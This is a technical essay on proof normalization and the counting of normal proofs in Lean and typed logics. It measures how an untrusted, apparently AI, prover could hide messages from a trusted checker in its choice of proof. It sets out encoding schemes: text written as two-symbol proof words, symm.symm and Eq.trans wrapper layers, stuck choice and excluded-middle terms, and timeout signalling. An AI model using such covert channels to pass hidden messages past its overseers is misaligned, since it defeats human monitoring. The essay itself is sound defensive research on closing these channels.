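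A trusted party can close the channel by reporting only whether a proof stays within the permitted axioms. Lean's `lake check` tool unintentionally has nearly the same effect. According to Artificial Wasteland, it lists the axioms used anywhere in a project, including Lean's own basic library, and it printed all three of Lean's standard axioms for a project whose only theorem used none. Because the list doesn't show which axioms a particular theorem uses, an auditor can't use it to check that theorem, and an accomplice can't learn anything from it.

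### Lean without the built-in rule

*Lean4Less* (Vaishnav) describes a translator that rewrites Lean proofs so that a smaller kernel, without built-in proof irrelevance, can check them. The aim is to export proofs to systems that lack it. The smaller theory instead assumes proof irrelevance as an axiom, called `prfIrrel`.

The translator is a modified type checker that follows the usual checking steps and records where they depend on two proofs being equal. If p and q are proofs of the same proposition, and T p and T q are types that mention them, Lean accepts an element of T p where an element of T q is required. The translator inserts a conversion from T p to T q there.

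```
def before (t : T p) : T q := t
def after  (t : T p) : T q := cast (congrArg T (prfIrrel p q)) t
```

`prfIrrel p q` proves p = q, `congrArg` turns this into T p = T q, and `cast` uses that equation to convert t. The conversion explicitly includes both proofs, which did not have to appear in the original line.

Vaishnav measured the overhead on Lean's standard library and on a mathlib module about the rational numbers, each with everything it imports.

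| | Standard library | Mathlib module |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and theorems | 29,859 | 113,899 |
| Share that used the rule or a close relative of it | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Size before and after | 226 MB, 261 MB (+15.5%) | 1,485 MB, 1,501 MB (+1.1%) |
| Checking time before and after | 2 min 19 s, 3 min 9 s (+36.0%) | 5 min 11 s, 5 min 44 s (+10.6%) |
| Time to translate | 18 min 2 s | 32 min 16 s |

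Despite these averages, a single definition sometimes took more than ten minutes to translate, and memory use has kept the tool from handling larger parts of mathlib. In a forum thread about the tool, Vaishnav (2025) warned that translated terms only get bigger, "much bigger, in some cases", and that the translation doesn't remove uses of choice or excluded middle.

So most of Lean's standard library never needed the built-in rule, and the rest can do without it with moderate overhead. The choice of kernel makes little difference to an untrusted prover's freedom, because the translator only adds conversions. Removing them gives back the original term, including every detour and spare lemma.

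## What normalizing a proof removes

A trusted party that wants the detours and spare lemmas gone can rewrite the proof before anyone else sees it. Normalization does this by running the proof as a program, with a handful of mechanical rules. A proof of "A and B" is treated as a pair that contains a proof of each part. In Lean's notation, the rules that Girard, Taylor and Lafont (1989) give in *Proofs and Types* look like this:

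```
(And.intro u v).left    →   u
(And.intro u v).right   →   v
(fun x => v) u          →   v, with u in place of x
```

The rules for pairs remove a pair that the proof builds only to take it apart. The rule for functions inlines a lemma by replacing each occurrence of its name `x` with a copy of its proof `u` in `v`, the argument that uses the lemma. Any expression that matches a rule's left-hand side is a detour, and a proof with no detours is in normal form.

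In 1934 Gerhard Gentzen showed that anything people can prove in pure logic with lemmas, they can also prove without them. He did this in a notation called sequent calculus, by showing that the cut rule, which handles every use of a lemma, is redundant. Dag Prawitz later developed the corresponding theory for natural deduction, the style of proof that terms like Lean's encode. Repeated rewriting turns any such proof into a normal one with the same assumptions and the same conclusion.

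### Reducing a small proof

This version of the swap theorem names a fact, adds an unnecessary lemma, and builds a pair just to take out its right half.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  have hp : p := h.left
  have spare : p := hp
  And.intro (And.intro hp h.right).right hp
```

The term and its reduction are as follows.

```
0   (fun hp => (fun spare => And.intro (And.intro hp h.right).right hp) hp) h.left
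1   (fun spare => And.intro (And.intro h.left h.right).right h.left) h.left
2   And.intro (And.intro h.left h.right).right h.left
3   And.intro h.right h.left
```

Line 1 replaces `hp` with its proof, `h.left`, in all three places. Line 2 drops the spare lemma because nothing mentions `spare`. Line 3 replaces `.right` applied to the pair with the pair's right half. No rule applies to line 3, which is the direct proof of the theorem.

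### Why each proof has exactly one normal form

Rewriting is only useful here if it always terminates, meaning that it stops after finitely many steps, and always gives the same result. Termination isn't obvious, because inlining a lemma can copy the detours inside the lemma's proof. Girard and colleagues handle the copying by giving each detour a degree, which measures how complex the statement at its centre is. At each step they remove a detour of the highest degree that has only lower-degree detours inside it. This can copy or create detours, but only of lower degree, so the number of detours of the highest degree falls by one each time. When none are left, they move to the next degree down. A harder argument shows that every other order of rewriting stops too.

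Rewriting is confluent if, whenever a proof t can be rewritten to both u and v, those two can be rewritten to some common proof w in zero or more steps. If u and v are both normal, no rule applies to either, so both must already equal w. Confluence therefore gives each proof at most one normal form, and termination ensures that it has at least one.

This is true up to the names of bound variables. `fun x => x` and `fun y => y` count as the same term, so a trusted party has to replace these names with positions before publishing anything.

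Nikolaou's primes experiment gives a larger example. In its small purpose-built proof checker, the plain Euclid proof and the version with a split-off lemma each normalize in seven steps to the same 78-node term. Across all possible orders of the steps, rewriting the plain Euclid proof can produce 128 different terms, but every order ends at that same term. Normalization raises the similarity score of the two versions from 0.512 to 1.

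### What goes and what stays

The eight swap files counted earlier all reduce to `And.intro h.right h.left`. If f is normalization, a prover limited to those files has zero residual bits instead of three. In general, normalization strips out:

- detours, including those that pass through a general claim only to use one instance of it;
- unused lemmas, together with everything the prover wrote inside their proofs;
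- local names, which either vanish with their lemmas or give way to positions;
- the order in which the proof introduced its lemmas.

*When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) includes the result that two derivations have the same normal form if they differ only in the order of independent steps.

Normal proofs in pure logic also have the subformula property, meaning that every formula in them is part of the conclusion or of an assumption. *New Proofs of Weak Normalization for Propositional Logic* (2026) describes this as valuable because it narrows the search for proofs. The property also stops a prover from introducing vocabulary found in neither the conclusion nor the assumptions. The restriction is weaker for statements with quantifiers. Girard and colleagues count every instance of "for all x, A(x)" as one of its parts, so the prover can still choose which instances to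 use.

Normalization leaves many other differences in place. Proofs based on different ideas usually stay different. In Nikolaou's checker, Goldbach's proof has a normal form of 86 nodes and Furstenberg's has one of 94, and neither is much closer to Euclid's than it was before. Differences in the level of detail at which proofs cite the library also remain. The more detailed version of Euclid's proof uses three small library lemmas where the plain version uses a single larger one. Because the normalizer treats library lemmas as fixed, the detailed version's normal form has 121 nodes instead of 78. Unfolding the library as well would remove that difference, but Nikolaou considers this infeasible for mathlib.

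The three rules also leave the prover another choice. If `f` proves "if p then q", so does `fun x => f x`, and both can be normal. Similarly, if `h` is a normal proof of "p and q", `And.intro h.left h.right` can be a second one. Each such place lets the prover choose one bit, unless the trusted party adds rules that always shrink the longer version (logicians call these eta rules). For functions, this extra rewriting takes time polynomial in the size of the normal form, according to *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms* (2023).

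Real Lean proofs are harder to merge by normalization than the textbook theory suggests. Nikolaou wrote three pairs of Lean proofs, with the second in each pair meant to be the same argument as the first, and normalized them without unfolding mathlib. The two proofs in each pair had different normal forms. For the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n, one proof used Lean's `induction` tactic and the other called the underlying induction principle by hand, and their normal forms had 862 and 1,514 nodes. The tactics had built terms of different shapes, which the normalization rules don't reduce to the same form. A prover that can choose its tactics therefore keeps some freedom even when it always uses the same argument.

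### Case analysis

A proof of "A or B" consists of a proof of one side and a tag recording which side it is. A program that uses the proof checks the tag and runs the matching branch. If the tag is visible, normalization keeps that branch and drops the other. If "A or B" is only an assumption, there is no tag to check, so the case analysis stays and can separate two steps that should cancel.

```
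(match h with | .inl a => And.intro a a | .inr a => And.intro a a).left
```

Both branches build a pair and `.left` immediately takes it apart, but none of the rules so far applies, because the case analysis is in between. The proof also passes through "A and A", which is not part of its conclusion or its assumption, so the subformula property fails. Girard and colleagues fix this with commuting conversions, which move the later step into each branch:

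```
match h with | .inl a => (And.intro a a).left | .inr a => (And.intro a a).left
```

The pair rule now works in both branches and leaves `a` in each. "Or", "there exists" and "false" all cause this problem, and any of seven kinds of step can follow each one, which makes 21 combinations. Termination and confluence still hold with the new rules, but Girard and colleagues regard the need for these rules as a defect of natural deduction. The rules Nikolaou applied to Lean proofs don't include commuting conversions, so a prover could keep those rules from removing a detour by putting a case analysis in the middle of it.

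Even these rules don't settle the order of independent case analyses. A proof can split on two assumptions in either order and end up with the same four branches, and both versions can be normal. An eta rule for "or" would make them equal, but comparing normal forms would then no longer be enough to decide equality. *Deciding equivalence with sums and the empty type* (2016) confirms that the basic rules alone give every term a unique normal form, then addresses the harder problem of the full equality. Researchers found a decision procedure for a language with both "or" and "false" only around that time.

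### When removing order is too expensive

In some logics it is clear when two proofs should count as equal, but checking whether they are may take too long. The standard example is multiplicative linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Two proofs are equivalent if swapping neighbouring steps that don't depend on each other can turn one into the other. For most of this logic, a proof can be drawn as a proof net, a graph that records how the parts of the proof connect and leaves out the order of the steps. Two proofs are equivalent exactly when they have the same net, and drawing the net takes linear time.

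The trouble comes from the logic's units, constants that act as an empty "and" and an empty "or". A proof can introduce the empty "or" at many points, so the net needs an extra link to attach it somewhere. No place is preferred, so equivalent proofs can have nets with different links. Heijltjes and Houston (2015) show in *Proof equivalence in MLL is PSPACE-complete* that deciding whether one net can be turned into another, by moving one link at a time and keeping the net valid at every step, is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof encodes a puzzle about reversing the arrows of a graph, which other researchers had used to show that various games are hard.

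This rules out a fast canonical form, assuming (as nearly everyone does) that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Anyone could use a fast canonical form to test equivalence quickly, by computing it for both proofs and comparing the results. Without such a form, a trusted party would publish one of many equivalent nets, and the prover's choice would affect which one.

Whether this obstacle arises depends on the logic. Acclavio, Heijltjes and Hughes (2026) prove in *Canonical Proof Nets for Intuitionistic Multiplicative Linear Logic* that the intuitionistic version, where every proof has a single conclusion, has canonical nets that are fast to compute. The conclusion gives the links a direction, and the canonical net is the one in which every link is as close to the conclusion as possible. Typed functional languages also avoid the obstacle because their terms have unique normal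 forms.

### Lafont's example

The problem is worse in classical logic, because the result of rewriting a proof can depend on the order of the steps. Yves Lafont gives an example in sequent calculus in an appendix to *Proofs and Types*. In this notation, A ⊢ B, C means that if A holds, then at least one of B and C does. The rules allow adding an unused assumption on the left or an unused alternative on the right. The example starts with any two proofs π and π′ of the same statement B, and any formula C.

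```
   π                     π′
  ⊢ B                   ⊢ B
 ───────  add C        ───────  add C
 ⊢ C, B                C ⊢ B
 ───────────────────────────── cut on C
            ⊢ B, B
            ──────  merge the copies
             ⊢ B
```

C serves as a lemma, although π doesn't prove it and π′ doesn't use it. One can eliminate the cut by keeping π and discarding π′, since the left side added C for no reason, or by keeping π′ and discarding π, since the right side did the same. The combined proof therefore reduces to either π or π′, apart from a copy of B that the proof adds and merges again.

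Suppose that rewriting a proof never changes which proof it is. Then the combined proof is the same as both π and π′, so π and π′ are the same. Since π and π′ were arbitrary proofs of B, all proofs of B are the same. The argument fails in intuitionistic logic, which allows only one formula on the right, so the line ⊢ C, B can't occur.

Using a formula repeatedly can cause the same problem as leaving it unused. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* shows that when both sides of a cut use the lemma more than once, one has to choose which side to duplicate.

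Another argument, which Došen traces to André Joyal in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, doesn't mention cuts. In intuitionistic logic with the usual equations for "false", any two proofs of a negation are equal. If classical logic also makes every A fully interchangeable with "not not A", then every statement behaves like a negation, so no statement has two different proofs.

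Several authors have tried to avoid the collapse. Some restrict the rewriting so that it always favors one side, such as the left. *On the semantics of proofs in classical sequent calculus* (2023) describes this as breaking the symmetry of the calculus, and discusses changing the calculus instead so that a cut-free proof can keep several alternatives. *Herbrand-Confluence* (2013) gives a weaker result. For a natural class of proofs, if rewriting never discards a subproof, all the normal forms use the same list of instances, though they may differ elsewhere. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) notes that other authors have found classical proofs that remain inequivalent despite Lafont's theorem.

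When the goal is to control a prover, a fixed rewriting order would at least make f a function, with one output per proof. If the trusted party leaves the order open, whoever runs the rewriting can choose between π and π′, so the freedom moves to them instead of being removed.

### Terms that axioms block

Lean gets its classical logic from axioms, not from sequents with several conclusions. These axioms block rewriting, just as axioms block type conversions in Rocq. An axiom provides an object without building it, so a step that takes the object apart has no building step to cancel, and the term gets stuck.

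Lean's *Axioms and Computation* gives a small example of a term that gets stuck during normalization. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 0 + x agree on every input, so an extensionality principle derived from `Quot.sound` proves that f = g. A program then uses this equation to convert 0 from the type of natural numbers to the same type. The conversion does nothing, but Lean's `#reduce` command doesn't simplify the result to 0. Compiled code returns 0 because the compiler has removed the proof. According to Lean's reference manual, stuck terms can also become very large.

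With the axiom of choice, a stuck term can hold on to the prover's witness.

```
noncomputable def a : Nat := Classical.choice ⟨17⟩
noncomputable def b : Nat := Classical.choice ⟨23⟩

example : a = b := rfl
```

Each definition applies the axiom to a proof that some natural number exists, and the witness is 17 in one definition and 23 in the other. The kernel accepts a = b by proof irrelevance. But neither term reduces, so an accomplice can still read the 17 or 23 after normalization.

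Excluded middle works similarly and is easier to use in an ordinary theorem. A prover can take any proposition r and split the proof into the case where r holds and the case where it doesn't. Lean derives excluded middle from choice, so nothing shows which case holds and the split never reduces. The normal form therefore still contains r, even if r has nothing to do with the theorem. Prawitz proposed a simplification that deletes a case analysis whose branches ignore their assumptions, but it doesn't help if the branches use them. Mathlib proofs routinely depend on choice, so auditors can't treat these stuck terms as suspicious.

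### When two proofs are the same

Logicians studied normal forms for a different reason, which was to determine when two written derivations represent the same proof. Around 1970 Prawitz, crediting Per Martin-Löf, proposed that they do exactly when the rewriting rules make them equivalent. Došen points out that nobody can expect to prove this claim, because it gives a precise definition of an informal idea, much as Church's thesis does for "computable function".

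Solomon Feferman objected that normalization loses information. Someone who proves that all numbers have a property and then applies this to 7 has done more than someone who checks 7 directly, but normalization can make the two proofs identical. Prawitz replied that he takes a proof to be the result of carrying out certain operations, not a collection of sentences. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* is closer to Feferman, since it counts the lemmas and concepts that an author introduces as part of the proof's content. A trusted party worried about hidden messages benefits from the loss Feferman described, since a prover could have used the lost information to encode something.

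Joachim Lambek suggested another test at about the same time. Under his test, two derivations are the same if they generalize in the same way when one replaces repeated letters with different ones and leaves the rules alone. For example, one can prove "(if p then p) and (if p then p)" by establishing "if p then p" as a lemma and using it twice, or by proving each half separately. Normalization turns the first proof into the second. But in the second proof one can change p to q in one half and the steps remain valid, which isn't possible with the shared lemma. The two proofs are therefore the same under Prawitz's test but different under Lambek's, where the choice of whether to share a lemma would still carry one bit of information.

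Došen thinks that Prawitz's test works well in intuitionistic logic but that Lambek's is more promising for classical logic. Under Lambek's test, the combined proof in Lafont's example differs from both π and π′, so the example doesn't force π and π′ to count as the same proof. However, when Došen was writing, nobody had extended Lambek's test to logic with quantifiers.

Došen also cites a result that Prawitz's equivalence, with the eta rules included, is maximal for the logic of "and" and "if ... then". This means that adding any further general equation between proofs makes all proofs of the same statement equal. A trusted party that wants a slightly coarser normal form, and adds such an equation to merge a few more proofs, therefore ends up with full proof irrelevance.

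## How many different normal proofs a statement can have

Publishing only the normal form of a proof removes all the prover's choice if the statement has exactly one normal proof. Many statements have more than one, and some very simple statements have so many that a prover can encode text by choosing among them. Here is one such statement and one of its normal proofs.

```
theorem word (A : Prop) : A → (A → A) → (A → A) → A :=
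  fun x f g => f (g (g (f x)))
```

This is trivial to prove, because `x` is already a proof of A. But `f` and `g` each turn a proof of A into another proof of A, and the prover can apply them any number of times, in any order. The rewriting rules don't change the resulting proofs, because they inline a function only when the proof contains its definition, and `f` and `g` are assumptions.

In a normal proof of this statement, whatever follows `fun x f g =>` is either `x` itself, or `f` or `g` applied to a smaller normal proof of A. So every normal proof is a word in two symbols, applied to `x`. If `f` means 0 and `g` means 1, the proof above reads 0110. Computers usually store an English letter as eight bits, so a two-letter text takes 16 symbols. This is the normal proof for "Hi":

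```
fun x f g =>
  f (g (f (f (g (f (f (f
  (f (g (g (f (g (f (f (g x)))))))))))))))
```

There are 2^n words of length n, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^n = 2^(n+1) − 1 words of length up to n. If a trusted party normalizes each proof and rejects anything longer than 16 symbols, an observer can still receive any of 131,071 different outputs, which is just under 17 residual bits. Without a length limit, the number of residual bits has no upper bound.

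The prover can send far less if the statement offers only one function. The normal proofs of A → (A → A) → A are `x`, `f x`, `f (f x)` and so on, which differ only in how many times they apply `f`. There are n + 1 proofs with at most n copies of `f`, so the prover can send log₂(n + 1) bits by choosing among them. It would need up to 65,535 copies of `f` to send any 16-bit message, compared with 16 function applications if the statement offered two functions.

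Lean's kernel treats all the words as equal, because they prove the same proposition. Normalization merges none of them.

### Merging only some of the proofs

The maximality result that Došen cites implies that no new general equation can merge only a few of these proofs. The two-symbol statement shows why. Suppose a trusted party tries to ignore the order of the symbols by adding the equation f (g x) = g (f x) for every A, x, f and g. Take any two proofs c and d of any statement B, and substitute B for A. Let f always return c and let g always return d. The left side then reduces to c and the right side to d, so c = d. Since B can be any statement, the equation makes all proofs of the same statement equal.

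Došen and Petrić prove the general result in *The Maximality of the Typed Lambda Calculus and of Cartesian Closed Categories* by adapting Böhm's theorem. Richard Statman and Alex Simpson had obtained the result earlier. Given two different normal terms and any two targets, Böhm's theorem shows how to construct inputs that send the first term to one target and the second to the other. In the example, those inputs are the two constant functions.

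The collapse only affects equations that hold everywhere in the logic, so a trusted party can still sort the symbols in proofs of this one statement before publishing them. The prover could then choose only how many copies of `f` and `g` to use, which leaves 153 possible outputs, or 7.3 bits, for proofs up to length 16.

### Statements with exactly one normal proof

According to Aoto and Ono (1994), in *Uniqueness of normal proofs in {→,∧}-fragment of NJ*, the question of which statements have only one normal proof came from category theory, where a coherence theorem shows that certain maps between two objects must all be the same. Mints (1977), in *Closed categories and the theory of proofs*, obtained such a theorem by translating the problem into proof theory. In the late 1970s, Mints proved that every provable balanced formula built from "if ... then" has exactly one normal proof, and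 Babaev and Solov'ev extended this to formulas with "and".

A formula is balanced if each letter occurs at most once negatively and at most once positively. An occurrence is negative if it lies to the left of an odd number of arrows, and positive otherwise. Roughly, a proof can get a fact at a negative occurrence and needs one at a positive occurrence.

Aoto and Ono showed that only negative occurrences need to be limited. A formula has at most one normal proof if every letter occurs negatively at most once, again with the eta rules in force. They compare two normal proofs of a letter P. If the last steps of the two proofs used different assumptions, both assumptions would have to end in P, and P would occur negatively twice. So both proofs use the same assumption, and they go on to compare the proofs of whatever that assumption requires. For compound formulas, they first have to break the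 formula into pieces of at most three letters.

| Statement | Negative and positive occurrences of each letter | Normal proofs |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q → q ∧ p | 1 and 1 | One |
| p → p ∧ p | 1 and 2 | One |
| p ∧ p → p | 2 and 1 | Two (take the left half or the right half) |
| A → (A → A) → A | 2 and 2 | One of each length |
| A → (A → A) → (A → A) → A | 3 and 3 | 2^n of length n |

The first row is the swap theorem. It is balanced, so every proof of it in this logic normalizes to the same term, including the eight files from the earlier example. The second row isn't balanced, but it meets Aoto and Ono's weaker condition.

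A formula can fail that condition and still have only one normal proof. Tatsuta (2006), in *Uniqueness of D-normal Proofs*, discusses a looser condition for formulas built from "if ... then", under which a letter may occur negatively several times as long as it never occurs positively. An example is p → p → q → q, where the proof has two sources for p but no use for either. Tatsuta also gives a formula that breaks even this condition:

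C → (D → B) → (C → B) → (B → A) → A

There are two ways to get B, one from D and one from C. Nothing supplies D, so the prover has to use C.

Aoto's *Uniqueness of normal proofs in implicational intuitionistic logic* (1999) gives a different kind of condition, which applies to minimal theorems. A theorem is minimal if it isn't a special case of another theorem, apart from renaming letters. If a minimal theorem built from "if ... then" has a proof that uses no compound assumption more than once, it has exactly one normal proof. Assumptions that are single letters can be used any number of times. For example, (A → A → B) → A → B has the proof `fun f x => f x x`. The theorem is minimal, since changing one A to another letter makes it unprovable. The proof uses the compound assumption `f` once and the single-letter assumption `x` twice, so there is no other normal proof. Yuichi Komori asked in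 1987 whether minimality alone guarantees a unique normal proof, and later work showed that it doesn't.

The two-symbol statement isn't minimal, because it is a special case of A → B → C → A, whose proof returns `x`, and also of A → (A → B) → (B → C) → C, whose proof returns `g (f x)`. Hirokawa (1991), in *Number of Proofs for Implicational Formulas*, reports a result with Komori that in BCK logic, where a proof may use each assumption at most once, the number of normal proofs of a formula equals the number of minimal theorems it is a special case of. Komori and Hirokawa (1993), in *The Number of Proofs for a BCK-Formula*, show exactly when a formula has a unique normal proof in this logic. Under the BCK restriction the two-symbol statement has only five normal proofs (`x`, `f x`, `g x`, `f (g x)` and `g (f x)`), so the choice among them can carry only 2.3 bits. The unlimited capacity therefore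 comes from reusing assumptions, which Lean and nearly all ordinary mathematics allow.

### Testing for a single proof

*Which simple types have a unique inhabitant?* (Scherer and Rémy, 2015) gives a procedure that takes any statement built from letters with "and", "or" and "if ... then" and returns no proof, one proof or two different proofs, depending on whether the statement has none, exactly one or more than one. Two proofs count as the same if the rewriting and eta rules make them equal, including the difficult eta rule for "or".

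Listing all proofs and deleting duplicates can run forever, because a search may keep producing new versions of one proof, for instance by repeating a case analysis. Scherer and Rémy avoid this with two techniques.

- The search splits on every "or" as soon as the assumptions make it available, and never splits on the same one again. This fixes the place of each case analysis in the proof.
- The search keeps at most two assumptions of the same formula, and abandons a branch when the same goal comes up for a third time. Scherer and Rémy prove that this loses nothing that matters. If a goal has two different proofs that draw on many copies of an assumption, it also has two that need only two copies.

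For (X → Y → Z) → (Y → X → Z), which swaps the order of two assumptions, the procedure finds exactly one proof. Another of their examples comes from programs that can fail with an error. As a logical statement, with E for the error, it is

(E ∨ (p → q)) → (E ∨ p) → (E ∨ q)

If both assumptions turn out to be proofs of E, the prover can use either one. This gives it one bit of choice, which is easy to overlook because the statement is so ordinary.

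The procedure doesn't cover "false". Once the assumptions contradict each other, all proofs count as equal, so adding an assumption can reduce the number of proofs from two to one. One of the shortcuts in Scherer and Rémy's implementation relies on this never happening.

### Counting normal proofs with a grammar

When there is more than one normal proof, a trusted party would want to know how many. Takahashi, Akama and Hirokawa showed in *Normal proofs and their grammar* (1996) that one can generate the normal proofs of a formula with a grammar, much as a grammar generates the sentences of a language. For formulas built from "if ... then", such a grammar needs two kinds of rule:

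1. To prove "if P then Q", write `fun`, add P to the list of available assumptions, and go on to prove Q.
2. To prove a single letter P, pick an available assumption that ends in P, and prove everything it requires.

All of the prover's freedom is in the second rule. After its three opening assumptions, the two-symbol statement gives this grammar:

W → x | f W | g W

The vertical bars separate the options. If w(k) is the number of words with k symbols, then w(0) = 1 and w(k+1) = 2·w(k), so w(k) = 2^k again.

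A statement with a function that needs two inputs, A → (A → A → A) → A, gives the following grammar:

T → x | p T T

Its normal proofs are binary trees. If T(z) is the series whose coefficient at z^n counts the proofs with n uses of `p`, the grammar gives the equation T(z) = 1 + z·T(z)², and the coefficients are the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on. There are 16,796 proofs with exactly ten uses of `p`, so choosing one can encode about 14 bits. As proofs get longer, the number of bits per use of `p` approaches two. Scherer and Rémy credit Zaionc (1995) with counting terms by solving polynomial equations of this kind.

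A grammar can need more symbols when the proof creates assumptions as it goes. In ((A → A) → A) → A, every use of the assumption `F` opens a new `fun`, whose variable is another proof of A. After n uses, the prover can finish with any of the n variables. In *Generating Normal Inhabitants of Types with a Common Structure*, Broda and Damas (2000) describe the 1996 construction as a context-free grammar extended to infinitely many symbols and rules, but they found that an ordinary finite grammar is enough.

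Here are the counts for the four statements when a trusted party accepts at most 16 uses of the available functions.

| Statement | Normal proofs | Residual bits |
|---|---|---|
| A → (A → A) → A | 17 | 4.1 |
| ((A → A) → A) → A | 136 | 7.1 |
| A → (A → A) → (A → A) → A | 131,071 | 17.0 |
| A → (A → A → A) → A | 48,760,367 | 25.5 |

Whether a cap is needed depends on whether the number of normal proofs is finite. Ben-Yelles showed in 1979 how to list the proofs when there are finitely many, and Hirokawa's algorithm also detects when there are infinitely many. There are infinitely many exactly when some normal proof within a certain depth has the same goal twice along one path. For example, `f x` is a proof of A that contains a smaller proof of A, `x`. Replacing the smaller proof with the larger one gives `f (f x)`, and this can be repeated forever. The depth limit is |α|·2^(|α|+1), where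 |α| is the number of letters and arrows in the formula. For the two-symbol statement, the limit is 45,056, although the repetition appears at the first step.

Later work made such calculations more systematic. *Inhabitation in Simply-Typed Lambda-Calculus through a Lambda-Calculus for Proof Search* (2016) represents all the normal proofs of a formula as one expression and computes their number from it. *A Unifying Framework for Type Inhabitation* shows that several of these problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though solving them may still take a very long time.

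### Theorems that people want proved

The uniqueness results seem to cover hardly any theorems of real interest. They apply to statements made of propositional letters and connectives, while ordinary mathematics also uses quantifiers, equations and induction. A proof in Lean can also cite any lemma in the library, which in effect adds an assumption. Aoto and Ono's condition allows only one source per letter, but Mathlib has a vast number of lemmas that end in an equation.

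A prover can rebuild the two-symbol example inside a proof about something else. If `h` proves a = b in Lean, so do `h.symm.symm`, which reverses the equation twice, and `Eq.trans rfl h`, which chains a = a with it. The prover can wrap `h` in any sequence of these two steps, and its choice at each layer encodes one bit. A normalizer that doesn't unfold library lemmas leaves the layers in place. If `h` is an assumption, the basic rewriting rules can't remove them even after the lemmas are unfolded, because the definitions use case analysis on `h`, and an assumption has no constructor for the rules to reduce. Case splits on excluded middle also fail to reduce, which allows more normal proofs. Under those rules, a Lean theorem with only one normal proof would be very unusual.

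The five proofs in Nikolaou's small checker that there are infinitely many primes have four different normal forms, so a prover limited to these five would still have two bits of choice after normalization. Two proofs can have different normal forms even when they compute the same thing. When Nikolaou ran Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs as programs on finite lists of primes, both returned the same missing prime, the least prime factor of one plus the product of the list. The usual equations for "false" would make all these proofs equal, because the theorem is a negation, but Nikolaou's normalizer doesn't include those equations.

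Nobody appears to have measured what share of mathlib's theorems have exactly one normal proof. The nearest evidence is about programs. Scherer and Rémy write that most types in a program have more than one inhabitant, and that those with only one tend to occur in routine code that connects other parts of the program. Three of the four operators they picked from a Haskell library were the only inhabitants of their types, but four is too small a sample to generalize from.

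No procedure could carry out such a survey for arbitrary Lean statements, because counting a statement's proofs would also reveal whether it has any. *Implementing Dependent Type Theory Inhabitation and Unification* (2026) notes that whether a statement has a proof is undecidable for the kind of logic Lean uses. A search can still show that a statement has more than one proof by finding two. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) describes a solver that searches exhaustively for proof terms and solved 84% of the Natural Number Game, a set of introductory exercises. But while a search is still running, finding one proof doesn't show that it is the only one.

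Even when a statement is known to have exactly one proof, that may not help much against an untrusted prover. Scherer and Rémy's procedure for checking uniqueness also constructs the proof, so a trusted party that can run it doesn't need to ask an AI for one. Nor is an AI needed for a statement with several normal proofs, as long as a trusted program can find them and publish the first in a fixed order. People turn to an untrusted prover when no such program finishes in reasonable time, and they can't expect to know how many normal proofs those statements have.

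## The cost of normalization, and when it never finishes

In the textbook logics, normalization always stops after finitely many steps, but there is no practical limit on the number of steps or the length of the result. In Lean's logic, normalization sometimes doesn't stop.

The extra length comes from copying. If a proof states a lemma once and uses it ten times, inlining produces ten copies of the lemma's proof. Lemmas that rely on other lemmas multiply the copies. Suppose a proof has 100 lemmas, and each one after the first uses the previous one twice. The proof might fit on a few pages, but inlining everything into the last lemma takes 2^99 copies of the first lemma's proof.

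### Applying the number two to itself

Proofs grow even faster when one lemma takes another as input. The standard example uses Church numerals, which represent the number n as a function that applies another function n times.

```
theorem two (A : Prop) : (A → A) → A → A :=
  fun f x => f (f x)
```

Apart from the order of its assumptions, this is the statement A → (A → A) → A, whose normal proofs differ only in how many copies of `f` they contain. `two` is the one with two copies. Because it works for every proposition A, it also works for A → A, so one copy of `two` can take another as its function. Here is the reduction, with the propositions left out:

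```
two two
fun x => two (two x)
fun x y => two x (two x y)
fun x y => two x (x (x y))
fun x y => x (x (x (x y)))
```

The result is the numeral 4. In general, applying the numeral m to the numeral n gives n^m, so applying k to `two` gives 2^k. Lean groups applications from the left, so each new `two` on the right turns the previous result into an exponent.

| Term | Copies of the function in the normal form |
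|---|---|
| `two two` | 4 |
| `two two two` | 16 |
| `two two two two` | 65,536 |
| `two two two two two` | 2^65,536 |

The last number has 19,729 digits. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so nobody could store this normal form. The kernel can still accept the five-word term quickly, because it only has to check that the types match.

This growth doesn't let the prover send a longer message. Normalization produces one output per proof, so a prover limited to files of 1,000 bits can't send more than 1,000 bits through their normal forms. However, the trusted party can't produce the output. If it sets a time limit and reports when a proof exceeds it, the prover can choose "took too long" as an additional output.

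A prover can send one bit by choosing between two proofs of a statement p, even when p has only one normal proof, `h`. Six copies of `two`, applied to the identity function and then to `h`, also prove p. The normal form of this second proof is `h`, but ordinary rewriting would need far more steps to reach it than any computer could carry out.

### How much longer proofs can get

A tower of n twos is 2 raised to the power 2, raised to the power 2, and so on, with n twos altogether. The numbers in the table are towers of two, three, four and five twos.

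In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that some theorems of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", force growth of this kind. Each constructed a series of theorems whose proofs grow modestly if lemmas are allowed. Without lemmas, the shortest proof of the nth theorem has a length of about 2^2^...^2, with n twos, and no normalization algorithm can produce a shorter one.

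The upper bound has the same form. The procedure of Girard and colleagues removes the most complex detours first, and removing all detours of one degree makes the proof at most exponentially longer. A proof whose most complex detour has degree d therefore grows by at most a tower of about d exponentials. Removing lemmas with simple statements adds relatively little length, while removing lemmas about functions of functions adds a great deal. In the numeral example, each additional `two` makes the proposition used by the leftmost `two` more complex.

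No method of comparing two proofs is fast in general, even if it avoids writing out their normal forms. Van den Berg and den Besten (2021) cite another theorem of Statman's, which shows that equality in the typed lambda calculus, the language of terms like those above, is not elementary recursive. This means that no tower of exponentials of any fixed height limits the time needed to decide it.

In 1984 the philosopher George Boolos published an example under the title *Don't Eliminate Cut*. It starts from four assumptions:

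- Addition is associative.
- d(x) = x + x.
- L holds of 1.
- If L holds of x, it holds of x + 1.

The conclusion is that L holds of d(d(...d(1)...)), with 128 copies of d. This number is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A proof without lemmas has to reach it by adding 1 each time.

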